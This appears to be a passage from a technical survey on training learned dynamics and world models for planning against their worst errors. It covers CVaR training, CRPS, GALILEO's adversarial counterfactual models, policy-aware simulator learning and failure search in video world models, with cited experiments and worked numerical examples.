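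Training on CVaR usually means minimising the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula over the model's parameters and the threshold t together. Examples with losses below t then contribute nothing to the gradient, and the gradients of the rest are multiplied by 1/α. At α = 0.01, a batch of 256 has on average 2.56 examples above the threshold, each with its gradient multiplied by 100, and about 8% of batches have none. If gradients vary as much among tail examples as among the others, the batch gradient is about ten times noisier than an ordinary average over all 256 examples. Matching that average's precision would take batches of 25,600.

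The data set also has to be larger. For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues prove that the CVaR measured on N examples differs from its true value by at most

(1/α) × √(log(2M/δ)/N)

where M is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the bound fails. At α = 0.01 this limit is 100 times the one for the mean, and making up for that would take 10,000 times as much data. The true cost is usually lower. An average over the αN tail examples has a random error proportional to 1/√(αN), so if tail losses vary about as much as other losses, 100 times as much data is enough.

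### Sampling hard examples more often

Curi and colleagues reduce the gradient noise with an algorithm called Ada-CVaR, which generalises the one by Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler. It changes how often training uses each example and leaves the size of its gradient alone:

1. Give all N examples the same probability.
2. Draw an example and update the model with an ordinary gradient step.
3. Raise the probability of that example according to its loss, with a larger increase if its probability was low.
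4. Keep every probability at or below 1/(αN), so that training cannot concentrate on fewer than a share α of the examples.

Training at first roughly minimises the mean error, then gradually shifts towards the largest errors. Curi and colleagues prove that, if an optimiser can solve each reweighted training problem, the result approaches the lowest possible CVaR on the training data. With deep networks, there is no guarantee that the optimiser can do this.

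In one of their comparisons, Ada-CVaR needed 7 passes through the data to reach 85% training accuracy, and ordinary training needed 9. Minimising the CVaR formula directly never got past 70%. On image classification, Ada-CVaR matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a lower CVaR. It also did better when some classes were much rarer in training than in testing. The advantage was large for one network and small for another. Curi and colleagues suggest that the second network may have fitted the training data almost perfectly, which would leave almost no large losses to reduce.

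Direct minimisation sometimes achieved a very low CVaR, but by predicting nearly equal probabilities for all classes, which avoids very large losses but is almost never useful. A dynamics model can do the same by predicting a wide spread for every input. Suppose model A must use one standard deviation σ for all inputs. Minimising its average NLL sets σ² to the mean squared error, so σ is 0.21 m/s. Minimising the CVaR of the NLL at 0.01 sets σ² to the mean squared error of the worst 1%, so σ is 2 m/s. The predicted mean is no better, and the model now predicts that a cart in the middle of an empty track could be moving in either direction.

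### A smooth version of the maximum

The plain maximum is hard to train on because only one example at a time affects the gradient. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, replace it with the log-sum-exp function. For J losses r₁, …, r_J and a positive number ψ, this is

(1/ψ) × log(exp(ψr₁) + … + exp(ψr_J))

The function's value is at least the largest loss and exceeds it by at most log(J)/ψ. The gradient weights each loss r in proportion to exp(ψr). For losses of 1, 2 and 3 and ψ = 1, the function equals 3.41 and the three losses receive 9%, 24% and 67% of the weight. At ψ = 5, it equals 3.001 and the largest loss receives more than 99%. With a moderate ψ, several high-loss examples contribute substantially to the gradient, and Montero-Manso and Scharth suggest raising ψ during training if necessary.

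They used this loss to train networks that forecast time series, on simulated data from many different processes. On 675 yearly series from a forecasting competition, the networks' largest squared error was about 15% smaller than that of maximum likelihood, but their errors on the easier series were slightly larger. The differences were similar but smaller when the comparison was with the same kind of network trained on average error, so part of the improvement over maximum likelihood came from the network and the simulated data.

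### A penalty on uneven losses

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, connect this kind of training to a variance. Like CVaR, their loss is the highest average that reweighting the data can produce, but with a different limit on the weights. If wᵢ is the weight of example i, with 1 meaning no change, they require

½ × [(w₁ − 1)² + … + (wₙ − 1)²] ≤ ρ

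The number ρ sets how much reweighting is allowed. To increase the average as much as possible within this limit, one should change each weight in proportion to how far the example's loss is from the mean. The highest average is then

mean loss + √(2ρ × variance of the losses / n)

The formula is exact if the losses vary enough that no weight has to become negative. Otherwise it is slightly too high.

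This variance measures how much a single model's loss differs from one example to the next, unlike the variance in the bias-variance decomposition. Model B has the same error everywhere, so its penalty is zero even if that error is pure bias.

Model A's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.40. With ρ = 5 and 1,000 recorded transitions, its penalty is 0.040, which raises its loss to 0.082 and makes B, at 0.0625, the better model. With 10,000 transitions, the penalty falls to 0.013, A's loss is 0.055, and A is better again. The penalty protects against chance variation in the training sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows. A planner's bias toward the wall does not shrink with more data, so an engineer who wants to protect against it would have to increase ρ along with n, whereas with CVaR α can stay fixed.

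Duchi and Namkoong found in their classification experiments that the robust loss improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. They also point out that the robust loss is inefficient when the model class contains the true model, because ordinary training is then already the best method for large samples and the robust loss adds an unnecessary bias.

### When noise fills the tail

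A tail loss doesn't distinguish large errors caused by a bad model from those caused by random noise in the outcomes. Even a perfect model makes some large errors if the outcomes are noisy. With Gaussian noise, the worst 1% of its squared errors average more than eight times the noise variance.

This causes the most trouble when some inputs are noisier than others. Suppose 5% of the cart's transitions cross a dusty patch where wheel slip adds unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Another 1% cross a small bump that always slows the cart by 0.5 m/s, which the model has not yet learned. A fifth of the dusty transitions, or 1% of all transitions, have errors above 1.28 m/s, so the worst 1% of errors all come from the dust. Training on CVaR at 0.01 would therefore try to fit unpredictable noise and leave out the bump, which the model could learn. Ordinary squared-error training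 would do better, because the errors on the dust mostly cancel while those at the bump always point in the same direction.

A learned σ does not fully solve this, because even when the model predicts σ correctly, the log σ term gives a noisy transition a higher NLL than a quiet one. With σ = 1 on the dust and σ = 0.5 at the bump, the worst 1% of NLLs would still all come from the dust.

Montero-Manso and Scharth can avoid the problem because they simulate their data. They generate several series from each process and average the loss over them before looking for the worst process, so chance errors largely cancel. An engineer could do something similar with a robot by repeating the same action from the same state, but ordinary logs rarely contain such repeats.

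### The opposite advice

If large errors are mostly noise, a loss should give them less influence. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, recommend this for dynamics models. They replace the NLL with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an outcome y is

average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. The first term rewards predictions close to the outcome, and the second keeps the predicted spread from collapsing. For a large error, the score grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square.

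Suppose the cart model predicts σ = 0.05 everywhere. Under NLL, the gradient on the predicted mean is 40 times as large for a missed bounce with an error of 2 m/s as for an ordinary error of 0.05 m/s. Under CRPS, it is only about 1.5 times as large. NLL also pushes σ up sharply after such a large error, while the CRPS gradient on σ has a fixed limit.

Brunzema and colleagues compared the two scores on networks whose last layer has a probability distribution over its weights. In one simulated system, the state moves around a loop at varying speed, and about 82% of the samples come from the slow parts. Under NLL, the larger errors in the fast parts inflated the model's noise estimate everywhere, while under CRPS the estimate stayed close to the true value. Across 18 simulated systems, models trained with CRPS generally ranked higher than their NLL counterparts. When the training loss was computed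 on the model's own rollouts, the NLL gradients became infinite or undefined on every chaotic system, but the CRPS gradients did not.

They also used recordings from the Mini Wheelbot, the unicycle robot that learned to race. The table gives median errors on those data.

| Training loss | One-step squared error | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| NLL, recorded states | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| CRPS, recorded states | 0.005 | 0.20 |
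| NLL, own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| CRPS, own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 |

Most of the improvement came from training on rollouts, which doubled the one-step error but made 100-step predictions more than ten times as accurate. CRPS then reduced the error by another third. Brunzema and colleagues leave tests of closed-loop control to future work.

CRPS would be the wrong choice for the cart because it gives model A an even larger advantage than mean squared error does. If a model predicts a single value, CRPS equals the absolute error, which is 0.07 for model A and 0.25 for model B. Model B's score is therefore 3.6 times model A's, while its mean squared error is only 1.5 times as large. A missed bounce and a faulty sensor reading can produce the same error of 2 m/s, and a loss computed from that number alone cannot distinguish them. An engineer has to find out whether the large errors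 recur under the same conditions. Errors that always occur at the same place on the track probably have a physical cause that the model should learn.

### Few tests in control

None of this evidence shows that a planner does better with a model trained on its worst errors. Few studies appear to test this directly by training a dynamics model on CVaR and then using it for MPC. *LILAD* (2025), which proposes dynamics models that adapt to new systems, uses CVaR training as a baseline. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* adds safety weights to a dynamics model's squared error and warns that this may increase the overall prediction error and so reduce the reward.

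The closest closed-loop result comes from imitation learning. In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the path an expert driver would take over the next 1.5 seconds, and a conventional controller followed that path in a racing simulator. Most of the recorded driving was on straight, empty road. After ordinary training, the car had 0.83 collisions per 100 miles. They then fine-tuned the network for one more pass through the data, using only the worst 10% of each batch. Its losses rose moderately on easy cases and fell on hard ones, and the car had no collisions.

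At the earlier rate, we would expect about four collisions in the roughly 480 miles the car drove, and the probability of none would be about 2% if collisions were independent. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the fine-tuned network also had extra training. But the network predicted what an expert would do, and no planner searched its predictions for errors that made an action look better than it was. A planner might still find any remaining errors in a dynamics model trained with CVaR.

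Some controllers apply CVaR to outcomes instead of training errors. In *Infusing model predictive control into meta-reinforcement learning for mobile robots* (2021), the planner limits the CVaR of how far a robot intrudes on the safe distance around moving obstacles. This reduces the risk from bad outcomes that the model predicts, but it cannot account for outcomes that the model omits. *Learning Controlled Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024) shows that if a cost lies between −1 and 1, the error in its CVaR at level α is at most 2/α times the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions. A model that omits a 1% chance of a collision has an L1 error of 0.02, so at α = 0.01 the bound is 4, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 2. The true CVaR at this level averages the worst 1% of outcomes, which may all be collisions that the model omits.

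## Training a model against the policy that exposes its worst errors

Training on CVaR protects against every reweighting of the recorded transitions up to a limit, including many that no policy could cause. For example, the cart can't hit the wall at every step, because it has to roll back between hits. Two methods consider only the reweightings that a policy could cause. They look for the policy on which the model does worst and train the model for that policy. One uses only recorded data, and the other collects new data.

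### A log that suggests the wrong sign

The method that uses only recorded data is GALILEO, from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*. They illustrate the problem with a ball that moves across a plane. At each step, the action a changes the ball's height y:

next y = y + a + noise

The policy that produced the data tried to keep the ball near a height of 62.5. It chose

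a = (62.5 − y)/15 + u

where u is a small random deviation. A larger a raises the ball, but in the data large values of a occur when the ball is low. Solving the second equation for y and substituting it into the first gives

next y = 62.5 − 14a + 15u + noise

A model that ignores y and predicts 62.5 − 14a is therefore nearly right on the recorded data, even though it gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained a network on such data in the ordinary way, it learned this false relationship. Its error was small for the original policy but much larger for policies that aimed at other heights. The cause is selection bias, since the log contains few examples of different actions in the same state.

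The mistake adds little to the average loss. If u has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the false rule has a mean squared error of 4.56, compared with 4 for the true rule. But if a planner increases the action by 1 in a given state, the false rule predicts that the ball will end up 14 lower, when it actually ends up 1 higher.

For a linear model, the problem is variance. A linear fit to y and a estimates the action's effect with a standard error of about 2/(0.05√N), or 40/√N. With 100 transitions the standard error is 4, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. With 6,400 transitions it is 0.5, and the sign is almost always right. If the policy never deviated from its rule, no amount of data could distinguish the two explanations.

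Statisticians often correct selection bias with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each example's weight by the probability that the policy that collected the data would choose that action. The weighted data resemble data from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. But a dynamics model has to make predictions for many policies, and each policy changes both the states the system reaches and the actions taken there.

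### The policy with the highest loss

GALILEO's objective covers all these policies at once. It looks for the model M that achieves

min over M of max over β of { average over the data of w(s, a) × [−log M(s′ | s, a)] }

Here β is a policy, and w(s, a) is how often β would visit that state and action in the real environment, divided by how often they appear together in the data. The weighted average is the NLL the model would have on data collected by β. The maximum is the NLL for the policy that makes it highest, and training then adjusts the model to reduce it.

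The largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the largest loss. An adversary that could visit states and actions in any proportion would therefore visit only the worst-predicted one, and training would fit a single point at a time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty on the squared visiting frequencies. If pᵢ is the share of visits to input i and Lᵢ is the expected NLL there, the adversary maximises

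(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …) − (c/2)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

They set c to the sum of all the losses, which makes the best shares proportional to the losses, pᵢ = Lᵢ/c. For losses of 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. Without the penalty, the shares would be 0%, 0% and 100%.

These weights are also larger for noisy transitions. The expected NLL at an input is the KL divergence between the true outcome distribution and the model's prediction, plus the entropy of the outcome, which measures its randomness. A fair coin toss has an NLL of 0.69 nats even under a perfect model, while a guaranteed outcome to which the model gives a probability of 0.6 has an NLL of 0.51 nats. The coin toss would receive more weight, although the model has nothing left to learn about it. CVaR has the same weakness on the cart's dusty patch.

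The formula has two other limitations. First, the NLL of a continuous quantity can be negative, as it is for the cart away from the wall, but a share of visits can't be. Second, there may be no policy that produces the required shares, for instance if a badly predicted state is hard to reach. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and treat the formula as an approximation.

Calculating the KL divergence would require the real transition probabilities, so GALILEO estimates the weights indirectly:

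1. Train a policy to imitate the logged one, with a little extra randomness.
2. Run this policy in the model to generate trajectories.
3. Train two networks, called discriminators, to tell real data from generated data. One receives the state, action and next state, and the other only the state and action.
4. Update the model to make its generated transitions look more realistic to the discriminators.
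5. Also increase the likelihood of the recorded transitions, with more weight on those where the model's predictions look unrealistic or the outcome is random.

GALILEO therefore never runs an adversarial policy, and its results are only indirect evidence about the min-max objective. Chen and colleagues tested the objective more directly in the ball example, where they generated data for many policies and repeatedly trained the model on whichever data set it predicted worst. The resulting model had a low error for every policy. GALILEO's errors on the other policies were similar, and its error on the original data was slightly higher than that of a model trained in the ordinary way.

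### Predictions for policies outside the log

Chen and colleagues then varied how much the logged policy deviated from its rule in nine tasks similar to the ball example. The table gives results for three. The first error measure adds up squared errors over the whole range of actions, and the second uses only the worst action in each state. Both are square roots, but their scales differ, so the first can be larger than the second. SCIGAN is an earlier adversarial method for estimating treatment effects.

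| Random deviations in the log | Error measure | GALILEO | Ordinary training | Inverse propensity weighting | SCIGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1, at every step | All actions | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Up to 1, at every step | Worst action | 3.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Up to 0.05, at every step | All actions | 4.7 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| Up to 0.05, at every step | Worst action | 4.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
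| Up to 0.05, at 5% of steps | All actions | 6.2 | 37.5 | 32.0 | 25.7 |
| Up to 0.05, at 5% of steps | Worst action | 5.3 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 17.5 |

Ordinary training matched GALILEO on the first measure when the log contained varied actions, but its worst-case error was larger. It failed on both measures when the actions varied little. On all nine tasks, GALILEO's worst-case error was the lowest or within 0.01 of the lowest.

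A second set of nine tasks used genetic data from cancer patients and simulated their responses to different treatment doses. GALILEO had the lowest error over all doses on eight of the nine. However, other methods had lower worst-case error on at least four tasks, including one where GALILEO's was 4.0 and SCIGAN's was 1.8. GALILEO's advantage therefore doesn't always come from smaller worst-case errors.

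On three simulated robots, Chen and colleagues trained models on data from a medium-skill policy and tested them on data from an expert and from a mixture of other policies. The table gives root mean squared errors, with GALILEO first and ordinary training second.

| Robot | Training data | Expert's data | Other policies' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.378 / 0.404 | 2.29 / 3.31 | 1.41 / 2.25 |
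| Walker2d | 0.490 / 0.467 | 1.51 / 1.83 | 0.97 / 1.24 |
| Hopper | 0.037 / 0.034 | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.41 / 0.57 |

GALILEO's error on the training data was 5% higher on Walker2d and 9% higher on Hopper, but 6% lower on HalfCheetah, so it lost little average accuracy. Its error on the expert's data was 17% to 31% lower on all three robots, but still three to nine times its error on the training data.

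To test whether the models could withstand exploitation, Chen and colleagues trained policies in them without pessimism. With rollouts of 1,000 steps, no model produced a reasonable policy. With 40 steps, policies trained in GALILEO's Hopper model earned a return of 53.5, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary model and 71 for training in the true simulator. On Walker2d, the corresponding returns were 61, 38 and 221. On HalfCheetah, every model failed, and the robot stood still or moved backwards.

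The real-world test used data from a food-delivery platform that pays couriers extra allowances at certain hours. Staff had offered larger allowances when couriers were scarce, so high pay coincided with low supply in the log. In almost all of the six cities tested, ordinary models predicted that raising allowances would reduce the supply of couriers. A planner that used these models would have cancelled the allowances. GALILEO's models predicted an increase in supply in all six cities.

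Chen and colleagues then used GALILEO's models for MPC. They split each city into two parts and, for 14 days, used the planned allowances in one and the staff's policy in the other. The planned allowances raised the share of orders that a courier accepted within five minutes by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points relative to the staff's policy. The test shows that the models were useful for planning, but not how much the adversarial training contributed, because no part of any city used a planner with an ordinary model.

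### Counting only the errors that change the return

GALILEO's objective uses NLL, so it penalises errors whether or not they affect the task. An earlier method had already tied the worst case to the return. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, define a loss for a model P, a weighting w and a value function V:

ℓ(w, V, P) = average over the data of w(s, a) × [expected V after the model's prediction − V(s′)]

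Training selects the model with the smallest worst-case |ℓ| over a set of weightings w and a set of value functions V. For any policy, one choice of w and V makes γℓ exactly equal to the error in the policy's predicted return. This w is the policy's visiting frequencies in the real environment divided by those in the data, and this V is the return that the model predicts from each state. If the sets contain this pair, the error can't exceed γ times the worst-case loss.

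This loss handles noise better than GALILEO's weights do. Under the true model, the random differences average to zero for every w and V, so unpredictable transitions get no extra weight when data are plentiful. The loss also ignores errors that don't matter for the task. If a model predicts that the cart will stop 2 m left of the parking spot and the cart stops 2 m to the right, the two positions may have the same value, in which case the error adds nothing to the loss.

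The sets are hard to choose. A set of weightings that is too small may not include the planner's actual behaviour, but if the set includes every possible weighting, the worst case again concentrates on single transitions. The data must also cover every state and action that the policy visits.

### A game between a model and a policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, define the worst case directly over policies:

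min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

Here V_π(M) is the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and V_π(M̂) is its expected return in the model. If the two differ by at most g for every policy, the policy that does best in the model has a real return at most 2g below that of the best policy. The argument is the same as for predicted and true plan costs. Unlike this adversary, which changes the policy to expose errors in the model, RAMBO changes the model to make the policy more cautious.

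Suppose a robot works in a room where a television shows static. A model that omits the static predicts every policy's return correctly, so its gap is zero. But training by maximum likelihood would use part of the model's capacity to represent the static.

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to learn a simulator, so Dann and colleagues first analyse a version of the game that uses it. In each of T rounds, an adversary chooses a policy, the learner chooses a model, and the learner's loss is the model's NLL on the states and actions that the policy visits. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. The average gap over the policies played is at most

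γR_max/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × √(½(L* + regret/T))

where R_max is the largest reward per step and L* is the average loss of that best single model. The proof combines the simulation lemma with Pinsker's inequality. Many online learning algorithms have a regret that grows more slowly than T, so the second term in the square root shrinks to zero.

The first term doesn't, even if the learner can represent the environment perfectly. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a single fair coin toss at the start of each run adds 0.69 nats to L*. The bound is then at least 583, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is this loose because the proof drops the entropy of the environment. If the proof keeps it, KL divergence replaces NLL in the bound, and a perfect model contributes nothing to L*. Either way, the bound covers only the policies that the adversary plays, so it guarantees less when the adversary is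 weak.

Dann and colleagues also argue that minimising total variation directly can be more efficient than maximum likelihood. In their proof, an event has a probability of 3/4 in a small share δ of rounds and 1/4 in the rest. Maximum likelihood learns the average probability, which is 0.3 when δ = 0.1. The prediction with the lowest average total variation is the median, 1/4, which is the probability in the common rounds. The median has an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for maximum likelihood. In the rare rounds, however, the median's error is 0.5, compared with 0.45 for maximum likelihood. A loss that is better suited to predicting returns on average can therefore be worse on rare cases.

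### One-step error as a reward

The likelihood game still requires a search over all policies, which can take a lot of computation. To avoid this search, Dann and colleagues replace the adversary with a critic, a network that scores transitions and learns to score real next states higher than predicted ones. The largest difference in average score a critic can achieve measures the distance between the true and predicted distributions. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, this difference is twice the total variation. If scores can change no faster than the next state does, it is the Wasserstein distance.

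The Wasserstein distance suits continuous states better than total variation, which can be as large for a velocity error of 0.05 m/s as for a missed bounce. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 for the small error and 2 for the missed bounce.

The critic measures errors on the recorded data, so a guarantee for other policies requires coverage. Suppose no policy's total discounted visits to a state and action exceed κ times their frequency in the data. Then

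largest gap ≤ γ·L_v·κ × average Wasserstein error on the data

where L_v limits how quickly the return predicted by the model changes with the state. If the wall accounts for 1% of the data and 20% of a policy's steps, κ is at least 2,000 at γ = 0.99, because the visits add up over an effective horizon of 100 steps. If nobody has recorded a collision, no finite κ exists.

Dann and colleagues therefore collect data where the model is wrong. They define an Error-MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. The Error-MDP has the real environment's dynamics, but its reward at each step is the model's one-step Wasserstein error. A policy that earns a high return in it collects as much model error as possible, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for such a policy. They prove that

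largest gap ≤ γ·L_v × highest possible return in the Error-MDP

The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. If the task's reward is the same everywhere, every policy has a gap of zero, no matter how much error it collects. The Error-MDP also loses the original objective's advantage with the television. A deterministic model can't reproduce random static, so a policy could earn reward forever by watching the screen. But a policy earns nothing from noise whose distribution the model predicts correctly, unlike under GALILEO's weighting.

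The practical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the data-collecting policy in the real environment.
2. Train the critic to separate real next states from predicted ones.
3. Train the model to reduce that separation.
4. Train the policy to reach transitions with a large critic error.

In the experiments on policy training, the adversarial policy's reward was an equal mix of critic error and the ordinary task reward. Without the task reward, the policy might explore irrelevant dynamics, such as how a robot moves after it has fallen over. Dann and colleagues also trained a second model on the collected data with an ordinary log-loss and used it as the final simulator. The adversarial policy therefore affected which data the simulator learned from, but the simulator was still trained on an average loss.

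### Testing the adversary

In a small two-dimensional example of this data collection, an agent must cross a square room through a gap in a wall. The gap covers a tenth of the room's height. Inside the gap and just before it, wind pushes the agent down by half the gap's width at every step. Uniformly sampled data contained too few examples of the wind for the model to learn it. The critic correctly found large errors at the wall and the gap, the algorithm collected more data there, and the final model predicted the wind. Dann and colleagues did not compare this model with one trained on an equal amount of extra uniform data.

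They then tested five simulated systems in which the initial data contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits. The algorithm could request a transition from any state and action. The table gives the root mean squared error over the whole state-action space and in the sensitive regions.

| System | Whole space, ordinary training | Whole space, adversarial data | Sensitive regions, ordinary training | Sensitive regions, adversarial data |
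|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

Errors in the sensitive regions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. Average error also fell on four systems but rose by 38% on Pendulum, where the model became less accurate on ordinary inputs.

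The comparison favours the adversarial method because the ordinary model was trained only on the biased initial data. The results show that data from sensitive regions help, but not that an adversary finds better data than uniform sampling or an ensemble's disagreement would. On HalfCheetah, the error in the sensitive regions was almost the same as the average, so we can learn little about rare errors from that system.

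The policy-training experiment used a fairer baseline. Each method collected a million steps in the real environment, and the baseline collected its data with a policy trained only for task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each final simulator, with no penalty for uncertainty. Policies trained in the adversarial method's simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks (two cart-pole tasks, a pendulum and a robot arm), while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three.

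The method trained its final simulator with log-loss, as the baseline did, so the difference in their data most likely explains the difference in their results. A policy trained only for reward soon stops making certain mistakes, so its data contains little about their consequences. A new policy makes those mistakes again inside the simulator, which may predict their consequences incorrectly. These tasks are simple, though, and a million steps is 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the method saves data.

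Adversarial training can also give the new samples too much weight. On Hopper, Dann and colleagues limited how much extra weight these samples could receive. The error in the sensitive regions was 0.140 with ordinary training and 0.077 with a limit of 3. Raising the limit to 10 increased the error to 0.119 and made it vary more between random seeds.

### New data and a model that can use it

Collecting data with policies that depend on the current model is an older idea. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly fitted a model, found a good policy in it, ran that policy in the real system and added the results to the training data. "Agnostic" means the analysis doesn't require the model class to contain the true system.

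This simpler loop already corrects many of the errors that planners exploit. If the cart model wrongly predicts a gentle stop at the wall, the planner drives there and records a collision. The loop is less likely to correct errors that make good plans look bad, because the planner avoids those plans and never records their outcomes. The gap in Dann and colleagues' objective counts both kinds of error, so their adversary can increase it by finding either kind.

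On a real robot, the search could cause damage, since the adversary would drive the cart into the wall to expose the model's errors. The search can also miss errors that the critic underestimates. The policy goes to states and actions where the critic overestimates the error, and the new data correct the estimate, but it may never collect the data needed to correct an underestimate. Dann and colleagues did not test their method on a fixed data set, although they suggest that reweighting might work. GALILEO needs no new data, but its theory assumes that the policy that collected the data could have taken any action in any state.

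The theoretical guarantee also requires a finite L_v. Dann and colleagues derive one by assuming that a step in the model, including the policy's response, can stretch distances only by a factor of less than 1/γ. A cart model that had learned to predict bounces would violate this condition, because a bounce greatly stretches small distances.

If the network can't represent a bounce, its error at the wall stays large even with new data, so the adversary keeps returning there and collisions become a growing share of the data. Once they exceed 1.5%, even ordinary squared-error training selects model B, whose error is 0.25 m/s everywhere, over model A. Predictions in the middle of the track then become five times less accurate, and the model still can't predict the bounce exactly.

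## Video and latent world models: finding failures and training on them

For a model that predicts images or compressed images, most combinations of values describe nothing that could happen, whereas most combinations of a cart's or pendulum's few state variables describe a possible state. An unrestricted search for the largest error in an image model would therefore probably end at an impossible state. To avoid this, engineers restrict the search, for example to starting positions that the simulator accepts, to small changes in recorded data, or to behaviour that resembles a human player's. The restriction determines which failures the search can find, and a planner may encounter others.

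### Searching a grid of starting positions

In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for inputs on which a model fails, without changing the model. They call this natural-input failure discovery. An input, such as a starting position, a goal or a few opening actions, is valid if the environment accepts it through its normal interface. For each input, the program runs the environment and the model from the same start with the same actions and compares the results. It can test only a fixed number of inputs because each test requires several rollouts.

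The main experiments use LeWorldModel on PushT. An input consists of the coordinates of the agent, the block and the goal. Each of the six coordinates can take five values, which gives 15,625 combinations. Removing those where the block starts too close to the agent or the goal leaves 12,016. An input's risk is the mean of its four largest errors across eight random seeds, where each error is measured on the last predicted state. The search score subtracts a penalty if too little happens in the rollout.

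Their search method, BasinLens, works as follows:

1. Test three random inputs.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of each untested input and how uncertain that estimate is. List the inputs for which the estimate plus a share of the uncertainty is highest.
3. Take the four worst inputs found so far and list every valid input that differs from one of them in a single coordinate.
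4. Test the most promising input on the two lists, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With 64 tests, BasinLens found an input with a score of at least 1.60 in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for the Gaussian process alone and 10.9% for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the Gaussian process could be due to chance (p = 0.061). The random-search result implies that only about 20 of the 12,016 inputs reach 1.60, and that random search would need over 400 tests to match BasinLens. If those 20 inputs scored 1.6 and all the others 0.6, they would raise the average by less than 0.002, so a benchmark that reports an average would not reveal them.

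A search for extreme values also selects inputs that were extreme only by chance, so Shi and colleagues retested the selected inputs on new random seeds. On a smaller grid of 576 inputs, the 24 selected inputs with complete results had a mean risk of 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the simulator's default start. The failures were therefore repeatable, but the margin was modest. Inputs selected by random search averaged 1.292, so the search method made little difference on this small grid.

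The check on nearby inputs gave a much clearer result. For each of the eight worst inputs on a grid of 3,510, they moved one coordinate at a time by one grid step and averaged the risk over the input and all its neighbours, again using new seeds. They did this for two separate sets of searches.

| Set of searches | Around the worst inputs | Around mid-scoring inputs | Around random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
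| First | 0.997 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| Second | 1.252 | 0.608 | 0.546 |

The worst inputs therefore lie in regions where the model predicts poorly. They matter more for planning than isolated points would, because a planner is more likely to enter a region than to hit a single exact input.

In TwoRoom, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels, because the predicted agent stopped moving after the first few steps while the real one continued. The network that converts latent states into positions contributed little to this increase, since its own error rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels. In 92 of 900 configurations on Wall, DINO-WM predicted that the agent would stay in the first room when it actually went through the door. Tian and colleagues found that faulty position data made a Wall model underestimate every movement, which may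 explain some of these cases. If so, the model makes the same error throughout the environment, and the search found where it has the largest effect.

Shi and colleagues gave priority to configurations close to the opening, so the 92 cases do not mean that the model fails at the door 10% of the time. They stress that a valid input need not be common. In PushT, the actions also came from a fixed policy, whereas a planner chooses its own actions.

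To see whether the failures affect control, they gave two MPC controllers the same candidate plans. One ranked the plans by the model's predictions and the other by running them in the simulator. Both used a score based on physical positions, so the flaw in latent distance that caused planning errors in TwoRoom could not affect the rankings. The table shows how much of the block's distance to the goal each controller removed. A negative number means the block ended up further away.

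| Starting inputs | Ranked by the model | Ranked by the simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction error | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Mid-scoring | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Exact predictions helped a great deal everywhere, but no more on the worst inputs than on mid-scoring ones. Each row covers only four inputs with eight seeds each, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, there is no sign here that prediction errors do the most harm on the inputs where they are largest.

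In four tests on Atari games, where an input was a random seed plus some opening moves, random search or a standard search method did better than BasinLens. BasinLens was most useful when an input had several distinct parts that affected one another, like the positions in PushT.

### Perturbing the recorded data

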